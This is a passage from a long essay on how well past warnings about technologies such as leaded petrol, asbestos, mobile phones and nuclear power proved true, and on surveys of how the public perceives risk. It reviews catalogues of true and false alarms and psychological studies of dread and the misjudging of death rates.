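Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. He had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, and found that lead from the air, the glassware and his own skin kept contaminating his samples. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory to get reliable figures.

In 1965 Patterson used measurements of rocks, soil and water to estimate that a person would carry about 2 milligrams of lead in a world without lead industries. The average American carried about 200. The amount Kehoe called normal was typical, but about a hundred times the natural amount. Kehoe refereed Patterson's paper and thought poorly of it, but recommended publishing it.

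Patterson calculated the figure of 2 milligrams because he had no uncontaminated people to test. He soon had better evidence from the Greenland ice sheet, where each year's snow preserves a sample of the air. In 1969 he and his colleagues reported that lead in the snow had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the sharpest increase after 1940. None of this proved that a hundredfold excess harmed anyone. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) treats the two men as representatives of opposing outlooks, Patterson's from public health and Kehoe's from industry.

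Needleman supplied the best-known evidence of harm. A blood test mainly shows the lead a child has absorbed in recent weeks, but teeth store it for years. In the 1970s he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. They then gave detailed tests to 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth and 100 with low levels.

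In 1979 the researchers reported an average IQ of 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. Judging by the reported significance level, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from under half a point to almost nine points. They checked 39 other explanations, including the mother's intelligence, and none accounted for it. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and they described more children as distractible and disorganised at each higher level.

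Nobody would notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points in one child. But if a population's average fell from 100 to 95.5 and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring below 70 would nearly double, from 2.3% to 4.5%.

Critics attacked the study for years. The psychologist Claire Ernhart questioned how Needleman had selected the children and handled the other variables, and in 1983 an expert panel at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that his data neither supported nor refuted his conclusion. He reanalysed the data, and the agency accepted the result. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for lead companies, and Needleman had been an expert witness for the government. His university and a federal office cleared him of misconduct but found errors in the work.

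By then the case rested on several studies. In 2005 researchers pooled data on 1,333 children from seven groups, most of whom doctors had followed since birth or infancy. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only another 1.9 points as it rose from 10 to 20. The damage per microgram was therefore greatest at levels far below the threshold that Kehoe had considered safe.

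### The end of leaded petrol

The EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol in February 1972, seven years before Needleman's study. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. The official in charge had trouble finding scientists willing to support the proposal publicly, because it contradicted the accepted view and few published studies supported it.

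Car makers needed unleaded petrol for a different reason. New cars would soon have catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean the exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum. The Oxford Lead Symposium recounts that the agency also regulated on health grounds because it feared engineers might develop converters that tolerated lead. The Ethyl company sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rules by five votes to four.

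Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the lead used in petrol. *Lead in petrol* (1990) also describes this pattern. Kehoe had believed that petrol contributed little to the lead in people's bodies. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

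Estimates of the total harm vary with how harm is defined. The Nation (2000) calculated that petrol had exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987, though the number depends on what level counts as toxic. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points per person and almost 6 for people born in the late 1960s. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so for earlier years they inferred children's blood lead from the amount of lead in the petrol sold. They then estimated the IQ loss using the relationship between blood lead and IQ found in earlier studies.

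The estimate for people born before the surveys is the least certain part. The link between lead and IQ comes from observational studies, which may not have fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. The total also includes lead from paint, pipes and food cans. If petrol supplied half the lead, removing it would have saved fewer than half the IQ points, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. A quarter of the total would still be about 200 million points.

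## Catalogues of past warnings: how many proved true and how they differed

Five famous cases cannot show how often warnings about new technologies prove true. That requires gathering many warnings without regard to how they ended, waiting until scientists have settled most of them, and counting how many were true.

Researchers have compiled several lists of past warnings since the 1970s, and their results seem to contradict one another. One study found that more than half of the warnings were true. Another concluded that most were false or unproven. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms.

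### Thirty-one alarms from the postwar news

In the 1970s Edward Lawless, of the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City, led a team that looked for episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. The team found more than 200 and wrote detailed histories of 45, which Lawless published in 1977. They meant the 45 to be representative but had no fixed rule for choosing them. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires, and workplace dangers such as mine disasters.

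Because the collection leaves out the workplace, it probably underrepresents hazards that the people at risk feared too little. Linemen, dial painters, insulation workers and the men at Bayway all faced far more danger than the general public.

Many of the alarms were too recent for Lawless to judge. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, returned to them about 25 years later. According to the summary of his research grant on Grantome, he planned to use hindsight to sort the true warnings from the false ones, then search for hallmarks that distinguished them. In a 2004 book, Mazur examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists others, about asbestos, X-rays and thalidomide,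 a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58%) true and 13 false. He expected critics to object that such verdicts depend on politics, since experts who dislike a technology tend to rate its risks higher. He replied that scientists reach broad agreement if they have enough time. They now agree, for example, that the chemicals once common in spray cans destroy the ozone layer.

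With only 31 cases, the actual share could plausibly lie anywhere between 41% and 74%, even if the cases were a random sample of all such alarms. They were not, and all of them came from American news in a single period. The 58% therefore describes warnings striking enough to reach the newspapers, and the rate among warnings that no reporter noticed could be quite different.

### What set the true warnings apart

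Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other health threats. The journalist J. W. Anderson describes both findings in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, his review of Mazur's book in *Resources* magazine.

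The source was the clearer mark. Warnings from scientists working in the usual way at established institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or campaigners. To see how much this helps, suppose that scientists raised 15 of the 31 warnings and others raised 16. The split in this table is invented, but it agrees with Mazur's totals and with that ratio:

| Source of the warning | True | False | Share true |
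|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists at recognised institutions | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Officials and campaigners | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| All | 18 | 13 | 58% |

Before people know the source, the odds that a warning is true are 18 to 13, or about 1.4 to 1. In the table, 12 of the 18 true warnings came from scientists, compared with 3 of the 13 false ones. A true warning is therefore about 2.9 times as likely as a false one to have a scientific source, and learning that a scientist raised it multiplies the odds by that amount:

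1.4 × 2.9 ≈ 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of being true. The figure would be nearer 87% if scientists had raised a third of the warnings instead of half, and nearer 70% if they had raised two thirds. The mark is useful, but under any of these splits many warnings from respectable laboratories would be wrong, and more than a third of those from officials and campaigners would be right.

It may also be weaker than it looks. If an alarm's source made no difference to whether it proved true, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But Mazur was looking for hallmarks, and someone who tests ten useless ones has about a one in four chance of finding at least one gap that rare. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on a new set of alarms.

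There is still reason to expect the difference to be real, because scientists usually have to get a result past colleagues and a journal before it reaches a newspaper, while an official or a campaigner can announce a preliminary finding the same day. In November 1959 the American health secretary told the public that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats, and sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving. *Resources* counts this among the false alarms.

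The independence of those who assess a technology may matter as much as their expertise. The geographer Robert Kates argued in *Managing Technological Hazards* that the best protection against technological surprises comes from basic scientists who understand a technology but do not help develop or produce it. He was troubled that people in biotechnology were becoming scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs at once, as many of those who warn about AI now are. The history of leaded petrol supports his argument. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist who foresaw that it would slowly poison people, did not work for the industry, but Robert Kehoe did.

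Many warnings break the pattern. Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* attacked DDT, had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers were already worried about contaminated cranberries and thalidomide. Her warning had neither of Mazur's marks, yet she was right that DDT harmed wildlife, and in 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as probably carcinogenic to people. Lucy Deane, who warned about asbestos dust in 1898, was a government inspector.

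Some false alarms since Mazur's period came from highly respected institutions. In 1981 Harvard researchers reported more pancreatic cancer among coffee drinkers, but later studies did not confirm the link. The 1998 paper that started the fear of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine came from a London teaching hospital and appeared in *The Lancet*. It described only 12 children, and its evidence for a link with autism was parents' or doctors' recollections of when the first signs appeared. In 2004 ten of its authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. The number of patients and the way researchers chose them are therefore better guides to a study's reliability than the name of the institution.

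Mazur also looked at how newspapers and broadcasters had handled each warning. Warnings were no more or less likely to be true when journalists or the people behind them had worked hard to get them extra coverage. This finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a moderate difference, such as 70% of the heavily promoted warnings being true and 45% of the rest, would probably not have shown up among only 31 warnings.

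But if the finding is roughly right, it helps explain how a public can fear some technologies too much and others too little. People who worry in proportion to the amount of news, as motorists seem to have done with leaded petrol, will be as frightened by false alarms as by true warnings, and will forget both about equally fast.

### Wildavsky's verdict

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was much more sceptical of warnings. His book *But is it true?* (Wildavsky, 1995) reviewed the evidence on some of the best-known American controversies since the cranberry scare, including DDT, saccharin, acid rain and Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls next to a buried chemical dump. According to a *New York Times* reviewer, he concluded that, apart from the thinning of the ozone layer, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible".

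False, negligible and unproven are three different findings. If a warning is false, the danger does not exist. A negligible danger exists but is too small to matter. An unproven danger may be large, and further research can still confirm it. Global warming was among Wildavsky's cases, and the evidence for it has become overwhelming since 1995. A list that groups unproven warnings with false ones will make alarm look foolish until the research is complete, which took half a century for asbestos.

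Wildavsky ended his book by rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. Someone who rejects that principle sees a lack of proof as a reason not to act, so it makes sense for them to count unproven cases against the people who raised the alarm. But a lack of proof does not show that the public's fear was greater than the risk.

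### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, who favoured the precautionary principle, worked in the opposite direction, starting from cases that other writers had called false alarms. For the first European volume of missed warnings, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

The largest source was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a booklet by Lieberman and Kwon for the American Council on Science and Health. Hansen and Tickner cite it for 28 of their 88 cases. Its stated rule was to include scares that had attracted wide attention and run their course, and to leave out those that were still going on, such as the one over breast implants.

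Sorting the 88 cases by verdict gives this result:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, global warming |
| Alarm on which no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
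| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation |

The other two regulatory false positives were the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the planting of extra maize in 1971. A fungus called southern corn leaf blight had ruined much of the American crop in 1970, so the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more the next year in case it returned. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. Influenza and fungus are not technologies, so only saccharin and food irradiation bear directly on how people judge new inventions.

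In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), the count of four out of 88 measures how often critics of regulation were right about the cases they complained of, under a strict definition. It does not support the original study's broader conclusion that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against precaution. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, one would have to start from a list of precautionary regulations and find out how many were unnecessary, and nobody has such a list.

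The definition excludes most of the candidates. It requires high confidence that the danger was absent, so the 32 undecided cases fail by default. If later evidence showed that all of them were harmless, and governments had acted on them all, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the 88. That upper limit is surely too high, but it shows how much the result depends on unfinished research.

Regulators may also make few mistakes of this kind because they seldom act early. Hansen and Tickner point out that an agency which admits to a danger invites lawsuits from the industry concerned and demands that it act. Agencies that wait for strong evidence will rarely regulate a harmless product, but they will often regulate a harmful one too late. Because the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful, a low count of one does not show that regulators have struck the right balance.

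### False alarms that governments ignored

Hansen and Tickner reasonably required government action because they were testing a principle about regulation, but that requirement is wrong for a history of public fear. The British parents who refused the MMR vaccine were mistaken whether or not health officials shared their fear, and so was anyone who gave up coffee to avoid pancreatic cancer.

Fear can also drive a product off the market without a regulator acting. Hansen and Tickner list Bendectin, an American drug for morning sickness, as an unregulated alarm. Parents sued its maker over birth defects, and in 1983 the company stopped selling it because the lawsuits had become too expensive. Later research found no link between the drug and birth defects, and in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients under another name. Pregnant women in the United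 States had gone thirty years without an approved drug for morning sickness.

But that group also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious pelvic infections and drove its maker into bankruptcy. The label reflects only what governments did, so each case has to be checked separately. At least four of the 11 look like clear false alarms: MMR, coffee, Bendectin and an alleged link between spermicides and birth defects. Adding them would double Hansen and Tickner's total from four to eight.

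### Real risks that people could still overfear

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count errors but argued that the classification used questionable criteria and treated many highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published their full list so that anyone could re-sort the cases.

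Hansen and Tickner's treatment of acid rain suggests that Cox was partly right. A large American research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had harmed certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce, but that most forests showed no known damage. Hansen and Tickner correctly call this a real risk, but someone who had expected most of America's forests to die would have been far too frightened.

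Benzene in Perrier water is a clearer example. In 1990 the company recalled its bottles after an American laboratory found traces of benzene in the water. Benzene causes leukaemia, so Hansen and Tickner again count the risk as real. But American regulators estimated that drinking about a pint of the water a day for life would raise a person's chance of cancer by roughly one in a million.

How hormone replacement therapy is classified depends on the same distinction. In 2002 a large American trial found about eight extra breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women taking a common form of the treatment. Hansen and Tickner class the danger as real. *Health Scares* (MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues, 2023) lists the treatment as a scare, which it defines as a reaction "substantially disproportionate to the risk involved". A real danger can meet that definition. Elsewhere the article describes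 scares as threats later shown to be unfounded, a much stronger claim that does not fit hormone replacement therapy.

Hansen and Tickner argue that critics who call the American halt in building nuclear reactors an overreaction to accidents ignore the cost of reactors and their waste. Cost did matter. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. But the cost of reactors has no bearing on whether people feared them too much. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, counting deaths from air pollution and Chernobyl. People who dreaded a reactor but lived calmly beside a coal plant probably misjudged which was more dangerous.

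### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Of the 32 undecided cases, scientists have since studied mobile phones the most. Phones emit radio waves, which, unlike X-rays, carry too little energy to break the chemical bonds in DNA. But by 2000 hundreds of millions of people were holding phones against their heads, and nobody could rule out that the radio waves caused harm slowly in some other way. Most of the reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted found no sign of harm in the first ten years of use but did not conclude that longer use was safe. Among people who had used a phone for at least ten years, some pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain showed more tumours on the side of the head where they held it.

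Studies like these ask patients who already have a tumour how they used a phone years earlier. A patient who suspects the phone may well remember holding it on the side where the tumour grew, even if they didn't. The largest such study, Interphone, was published in 2010 and covered 13 countries. Regular users had about 20% less risk of glioma, a common type of brain cancer, than other people, while the 10% of users who reported the most hours of calls had 40% more. Since hardly anyone believes that phones prevent brain cancer, the reduced risk is a sign of bias in the method, and bias could also have produced the increased risk.

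In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed radiofrequency radiation, the kind mobile phones emit, as "possibly carcinogenic", meaning the evidence was limited. MacKrill and colleagues note that the phrase sounds alarming, although pickled vegetables and carpentry have had the same classification.

Researchers can avoid faulty memories by asking healthy people about their phones and then waiting to see who falls ill. Two large studies did so:

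- The Million Women Study followed about 776,000 British women for an average of 14 years, during which 3,268 developed brain tumours. Phone users had 3% fewer than non-users, a difference well within chance. Fewer than one in five users talked for even half an hour a week, so the study could not say much about heavy use.
- COSMOS, which reported in 2024, followed about 265,000 people in five European countries. Those who had used a phone for more than 15 years had no more gliomas than the rest. The heaviest callers had 7% more, but with only 149 gliomas in the whole study, the true effect could have been anything from a 38% reduction to an 86% increase.

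National records help to rule out a large effect. MacKrill and colleagues cite American figures showing that diagnoses of brain and other nervous system cancers fell over about 15 years while phones spread to nearly everyone. If phones had doubled the risk for all their users, that could hardly have happened. The records are much less good at detecting a small effect. Suppose phones raised the risk by 40%, but only for the heaviest-using tenth of the population:

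0.1 × 40% = 4%

A rise of 4% in the national rate could easily disappear among changes in diagnosis.

A 2024 review for the World Health Organization pooled the human studies and concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phone use does not raise the risk of brain cancer. Some doubt remains because male rats developed rare heart tumours after receiving strong radiation over their whole bodies for nine hours a day. Those doses were far higher than a caller receives, and the irradiated rats lived longer than the unexposed rats.

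This evidence probably passes Hansen and Tickner's 67% test for adults who have used a phone normally for about 15 years. But in countries where officials only advised people to use a headset, mobile phones would count as an unregulated alarm, like coffee, rather than a regulatory false positive.

New evidence on the undecided cases has been reassuring for some but not all. In 2016 the American National Academies found no sign that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than other crops. But the list also includes Teflon, and in 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers had long used to make it, as carcinogenic to humans. This does not mean that non-stick pans cause cancer, and people living near the factories had more reason to worry than people who owned the pans.

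Studies did not confirm that breast implants caused the immune diseases that had frightened women in the 1990s, but in 2011 American regulators reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, and later evidence confirmed it. The 1998 booklet treated the question of nitrites in bacon as settled, but in 2015 the cancer agency classed processed meat as a cause of bowel cancer, and compounds that form from nitrites are among the suspected causes. By then American producers had cut the nitrite left in cured meat to about a fifth of its former level, after regulators ordered them in 1978 to use less and to add a form of vitamin C. Bacon stayed on sale and botulism did not return, so the precaution had little downside, whether or not the suspicion is right.

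### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted. Imagine 100 alarms (the numbers are invented), of which 40 prove true, 30 prove false and 30 remain unresolved. Governments acted on six of the false ones. Three people could then describe the same history as follows:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the settled alarms were true? | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% |
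| How many alarms were false or unproven? | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| On how many false alarms did a government act? | 6 ÷ 100 | 6% |

The first resembles Mazur's question, the second Wildavsky's, and the third Hansen and Tickner's. All three answers are correct, but a reader who saw only one would be badly misled about the other two.

The catalogues also drew their cases from different sources. Lawless's team looked for alarms in the news, Wildavsky chose famous controversies, and Hansen and Tickner used other people's complaints about overreaction. MacKrill and colleagues collected only scares, so the share of true warnings in their list is close to zero by design. Only Lawless's collection comes close to a fair sample, so Mazur's 58% is the best available estimate for postwar American health alarms, though a rough one.

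Reviewers disagree even about the same cases. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of their 88 alleged false alarms to Mazur's book, and accept none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. They class two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. They also attribute seven to Wildavsky, and class five of those as real risks. Mazur thought research on power lines had failed to support a noticeable increase in leukaemia, while Hansen and Tickner left the question of electromagnetic fields undecided.

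### Whether anyone was frightened

All these lists record whether warnings proved true, not whether the public's fear matched the danger. People can fear a real danger too much, as some probably did with hormone replacement therapy. A false warning can also leave most people unmoved. By 2010 there were about five billion mobile phone subscriptions worldwide, which suggests that fear of brain cancer kept few people from buying a phone despite the newspaper reports, though some buyers may have been worried.

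A list of warnings also cannot include a danger that nobody warned about. In the 1980s, Kates estimated in *Managing Technological Hazards* that hazards surprised the world about twice a year. One of his examples was toxic shock syndrome, a sudden and sometimes fatal illness that doctors linked to highly absorbent tampons. Women who used them in 1978 had no warning. The most complete cases of too little fear are of this kind, and they are missing from a catalogue of alarms until someone falls ill and a reporter hears of it.

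The general level of worry also changes over time. Mazur (1996) wrote that by the 1980s many Americans had become so afraid of chemicals and radiation that commentators spoke of "chemophobia", and he doubted that better scientific knowledge could fully explain this fear. The same warning might therefore have frightened far more people in 1985 than in 1950, even if the danger had not changed.

Surveys occasionally recorded how worried people were at the time. In 2006 an assassin in London poisoned the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium, which left traces in hotels, offices and restaurants. MacKrill and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of Londoners said their own health was at risk. In a city of more than seven million, that is equivalent to about 900,000 people, almost none of whom had been near the poison.

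## Surveys and experiments on what makes a technology seem dangerous

The survey of Londoners after Litvinenko's poisoning recorded how many people were worried, but not why some dangers frighten people more than others. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to rate long lists of hazards. We can learn a good deal from their surveys about what frightens people, but much less about whether the fear is too great or too small.

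### Risks that people already accept

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had run a company that built nuclear reactors, wanted to know how safe a new technology had to be before people would accept it. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he tried to infer this from existing death rates rather than by asking the public. He assumed that a society settles by trial and error on a tolerable balance between a technology's dangers and its benefits. He worked out the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and living with electric power, and put a money value on the benefits.

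Starr concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from activities imposed on them. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people could accept eight times the risk from a technology that was twice as useful. These figures were not robust, and the risk analysts Otway and Cohen later drew quite different curves from the same data.

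Starr's method also depends on people knowing what risks they are running. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years, so by this reasoning he had accepted its dangers, although he and his workmates believed that the dust dissolved in their lungs. Because the method treats any risk people put up with as acceptable, it cannot be used to detect when a public fears something too little.

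### Thirty hazards on nine scales

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Some people judged each item's benefit to society and others judged the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 50 seemed five times as risky as the lowest one.

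Everyone then rated the 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

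Answers on different scales overlap a great deal. Hazards that seem new, for example, also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis finds a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the overlaps. It gives each scale a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the scale and the factor are related. If the factors are independent, one can estimate the correlation between any two scales by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the results.

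Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans and published figures that show how this works. The dread scale had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90 on the two factors, and the fatality scale had −0.70 and 0.67:

(−0.20 × −0.70) + (0.90 × 0.67) ≈ 0.74

The correlation between the two scales was 0.75. The two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine sets of ratings, so a hazard's scores on those factors capture most of the information in its nine ratings.

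Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales have high loadings. They usually call one factor "dread", for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and hard to control. They call the other "unfamiliarity" or "unknown risk", for hazards that seem new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. In 1978 the scales did not divide this neatly. The dread scale loaded slightly more on the unfamiliarity factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60), and controllability loaded almost entirely on unfamiliarity. By 2013 both scales loaded mainly on the dread factor.

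Other hazards can produce a different pattern. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed American opinion of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophe, dread and fatality still grouped together, but for half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* covers more hazards than earlier research, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence.

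### Where the older technologies fell

Four of the technologies on the 30-item list received these average scores in 2013:

| Technology | Judged risk of dying (lowest item = 10) | Dread (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Unknown to those exposed (1–7) | Age of the risk (7 = old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Railways | 35 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Electric power | 33 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
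| X-rays | 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Respondents considered only handguns riskier than nuclear power. They gave railways the fourth highest score for killing many people at once, but a below-average score for dread. They knew that a train crash can be a catastrophe but could think about it calmly, perhaps because they had grown up with trains.

Asbestos was not among the 30 items, but it appears in a larger study that Paul Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987). Students rated hazards on 18 scales, and Slovic mapped 81 of the hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. Asbestos insulation and nuclear reactor accidents were both dreaded and unfamiliar. Railway collisions were dreaded but familiar, while diagnostic X-rays were unfamiliar but not much dreaded. Electric shocks from household wiring were neither dreaded nor unfamiliar.

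These positions don't show how people saw the technologies when they were new. The students rated asbestos in the late 1970s, after Irving Selikoff's studies and Borel's lawsuit had made its dangers public. An insulation worker in 1935 might have scored it very differently, but no such survey was done then. By the late 1970s, railways had been carrying passengers for almost 150 years and electric light had been in the streets for almost a century. Only nuclear power, which began supplying American homes in 1957, was still as young as about two decades.

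Technologies also seem less new over time. Between the 1978 and 2013 surveys, the average score for how old the 30 risks seemed rose from 4.4 to 5.3, and nuclear power went from an extreme case on the unfamiliarity factor to tenth of 30. The two samples were small and different, so the size of the change is uncertain, but one would expect a change in this direction after another 35 years of living with the same technologies.

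These surveys give little support to the idea that the public fears whatever is new. In 1978 the judged risk of an item correlated with how much people dreaded it and how likely a mishap was to be fatal (both at about 0.65), but its correlation with newness was close to zero. In 2013 items that scored higher on the dread factor again seemed riskier, but those that scored higher on unfamiliarity seemed *less* risky. Handguns and smoking, for example, seemed risky even though they are thoroughly familiar.

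That result is tentative. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the effects of all nine scales, newer hazards did seem riskier. But newness is so closely correlated with poor understanding that 30 items are too few to separate their effects reliably. Hardly anything on the list was really new, even in 1978.

### Guessing how many people die

A rating of 64 for nuclear power has no unit, so it cannot be right or wrong. To measure error, researchers need to ask questions with known answers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) did this in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, which asked students and League members about the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. Of the early studies, it measured most directly whether people overestimated or underestimated a risk.

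In one experiment, students saw two causes of death at a time and chose the one that killed more people:

| More common cause | Less common cause | Ratio of deaths | Students who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Diabetes | 19 to 1 | 97% |
| All diseases | All accidents | 15 to 1 | 57% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 to 1 | 42% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 to 1 | 37% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.9 to 1 | 20% |

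Random guessing would give the right answer half the time. The students did worse than that on the last three pairs, so they must have had mistaken beliefs, not just a lack of information.

In other experiments, people estimated yearly deaths from different causes. They guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Botulism, a form of food poisoning, killed about two Americans a year, but the typical guess was well over a hundred. Some of this error is what one would expect from anyone who is unsure and avoids extreme guesses.

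The second error was that people gave higher figures for accidents, homicide, floods, tornadoes, and pregnancy and childbirth than for other causes with similar death tolls, and lower figures for diabetes, stroke, asthma, emphysema and tuberculosis. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed 11 times as many.

In this research, people could therefore "overestimate" homicide compared with equally common diseases and still guess too low a number. Their guesses also depended on a hint. The researchers told some people that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and told others that electrocution killed 1,000, and the first group's estimates were two to five times as high. As an invented example, suppose a cause kills 2,000 people a year, and the typical guess is 1,000 after the small hint and 3,000 after the large one. The same public would seem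 to fear it too little in one experiment and too much in the other. Comparisons between causes are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

People may make the second error because they judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Newspapers supply many of the examples. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers in the 1970s and found about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly a hundred times as many people.

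Pachur (2024) disputes the usual conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*. Newspapers do give too much space to dramatic deaths, but he found no consistent sign that people's estimates share this bias. The students still misjudged tornadoes and botulism, but a historian should not assume that an early public overestimated a danger just because the deaths were dramatic and newspapers covered them heavily.

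### Few expected deaths and a great deal of fear

In 1979 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published estimates that League members had made of the deaths each technology causes in an average year. The members also estimated how many times higher the toll would be in a particularly disastrous year:

| Technology | Technical estimate of yearly deaths | League members' estimate | Multiplier for a disastrous year |
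|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 1.6 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 1.9 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Railways | 1,950 | 190 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 107 |

League members' estimates were lower than the technical estimates for all five technologies, though some of the technical estimates were rough. If fear means the number of deaths a person expects, the members feared all five too little. Yet they ranked nuclear power first for risk, even though they expected it to cause fewer deaths than anything else on the list of 30.

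The possibility of a disaster explains only part of this. The members' typical answers implied that nuclear power would kill 20 × 107, or about 2,100 people, in a disastrous year, less than a tenth of the number they thought cars killed in an ordinary one, though some members expected a disaster to kill 100,000 or more. So when they called nuclear power risky, they must have meant something besides the likely number of deaths.

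The researchers put the same questions to 15 professional risk assessors, whose rankings followed the yearly death tolls closely. They placed nuclear power 20th. They also thought that X-rays, electric power and railways were riskier than the League members did:

| Technology | Rank among League members | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Electric power | 18 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |
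| Railways | 24 | 19 |

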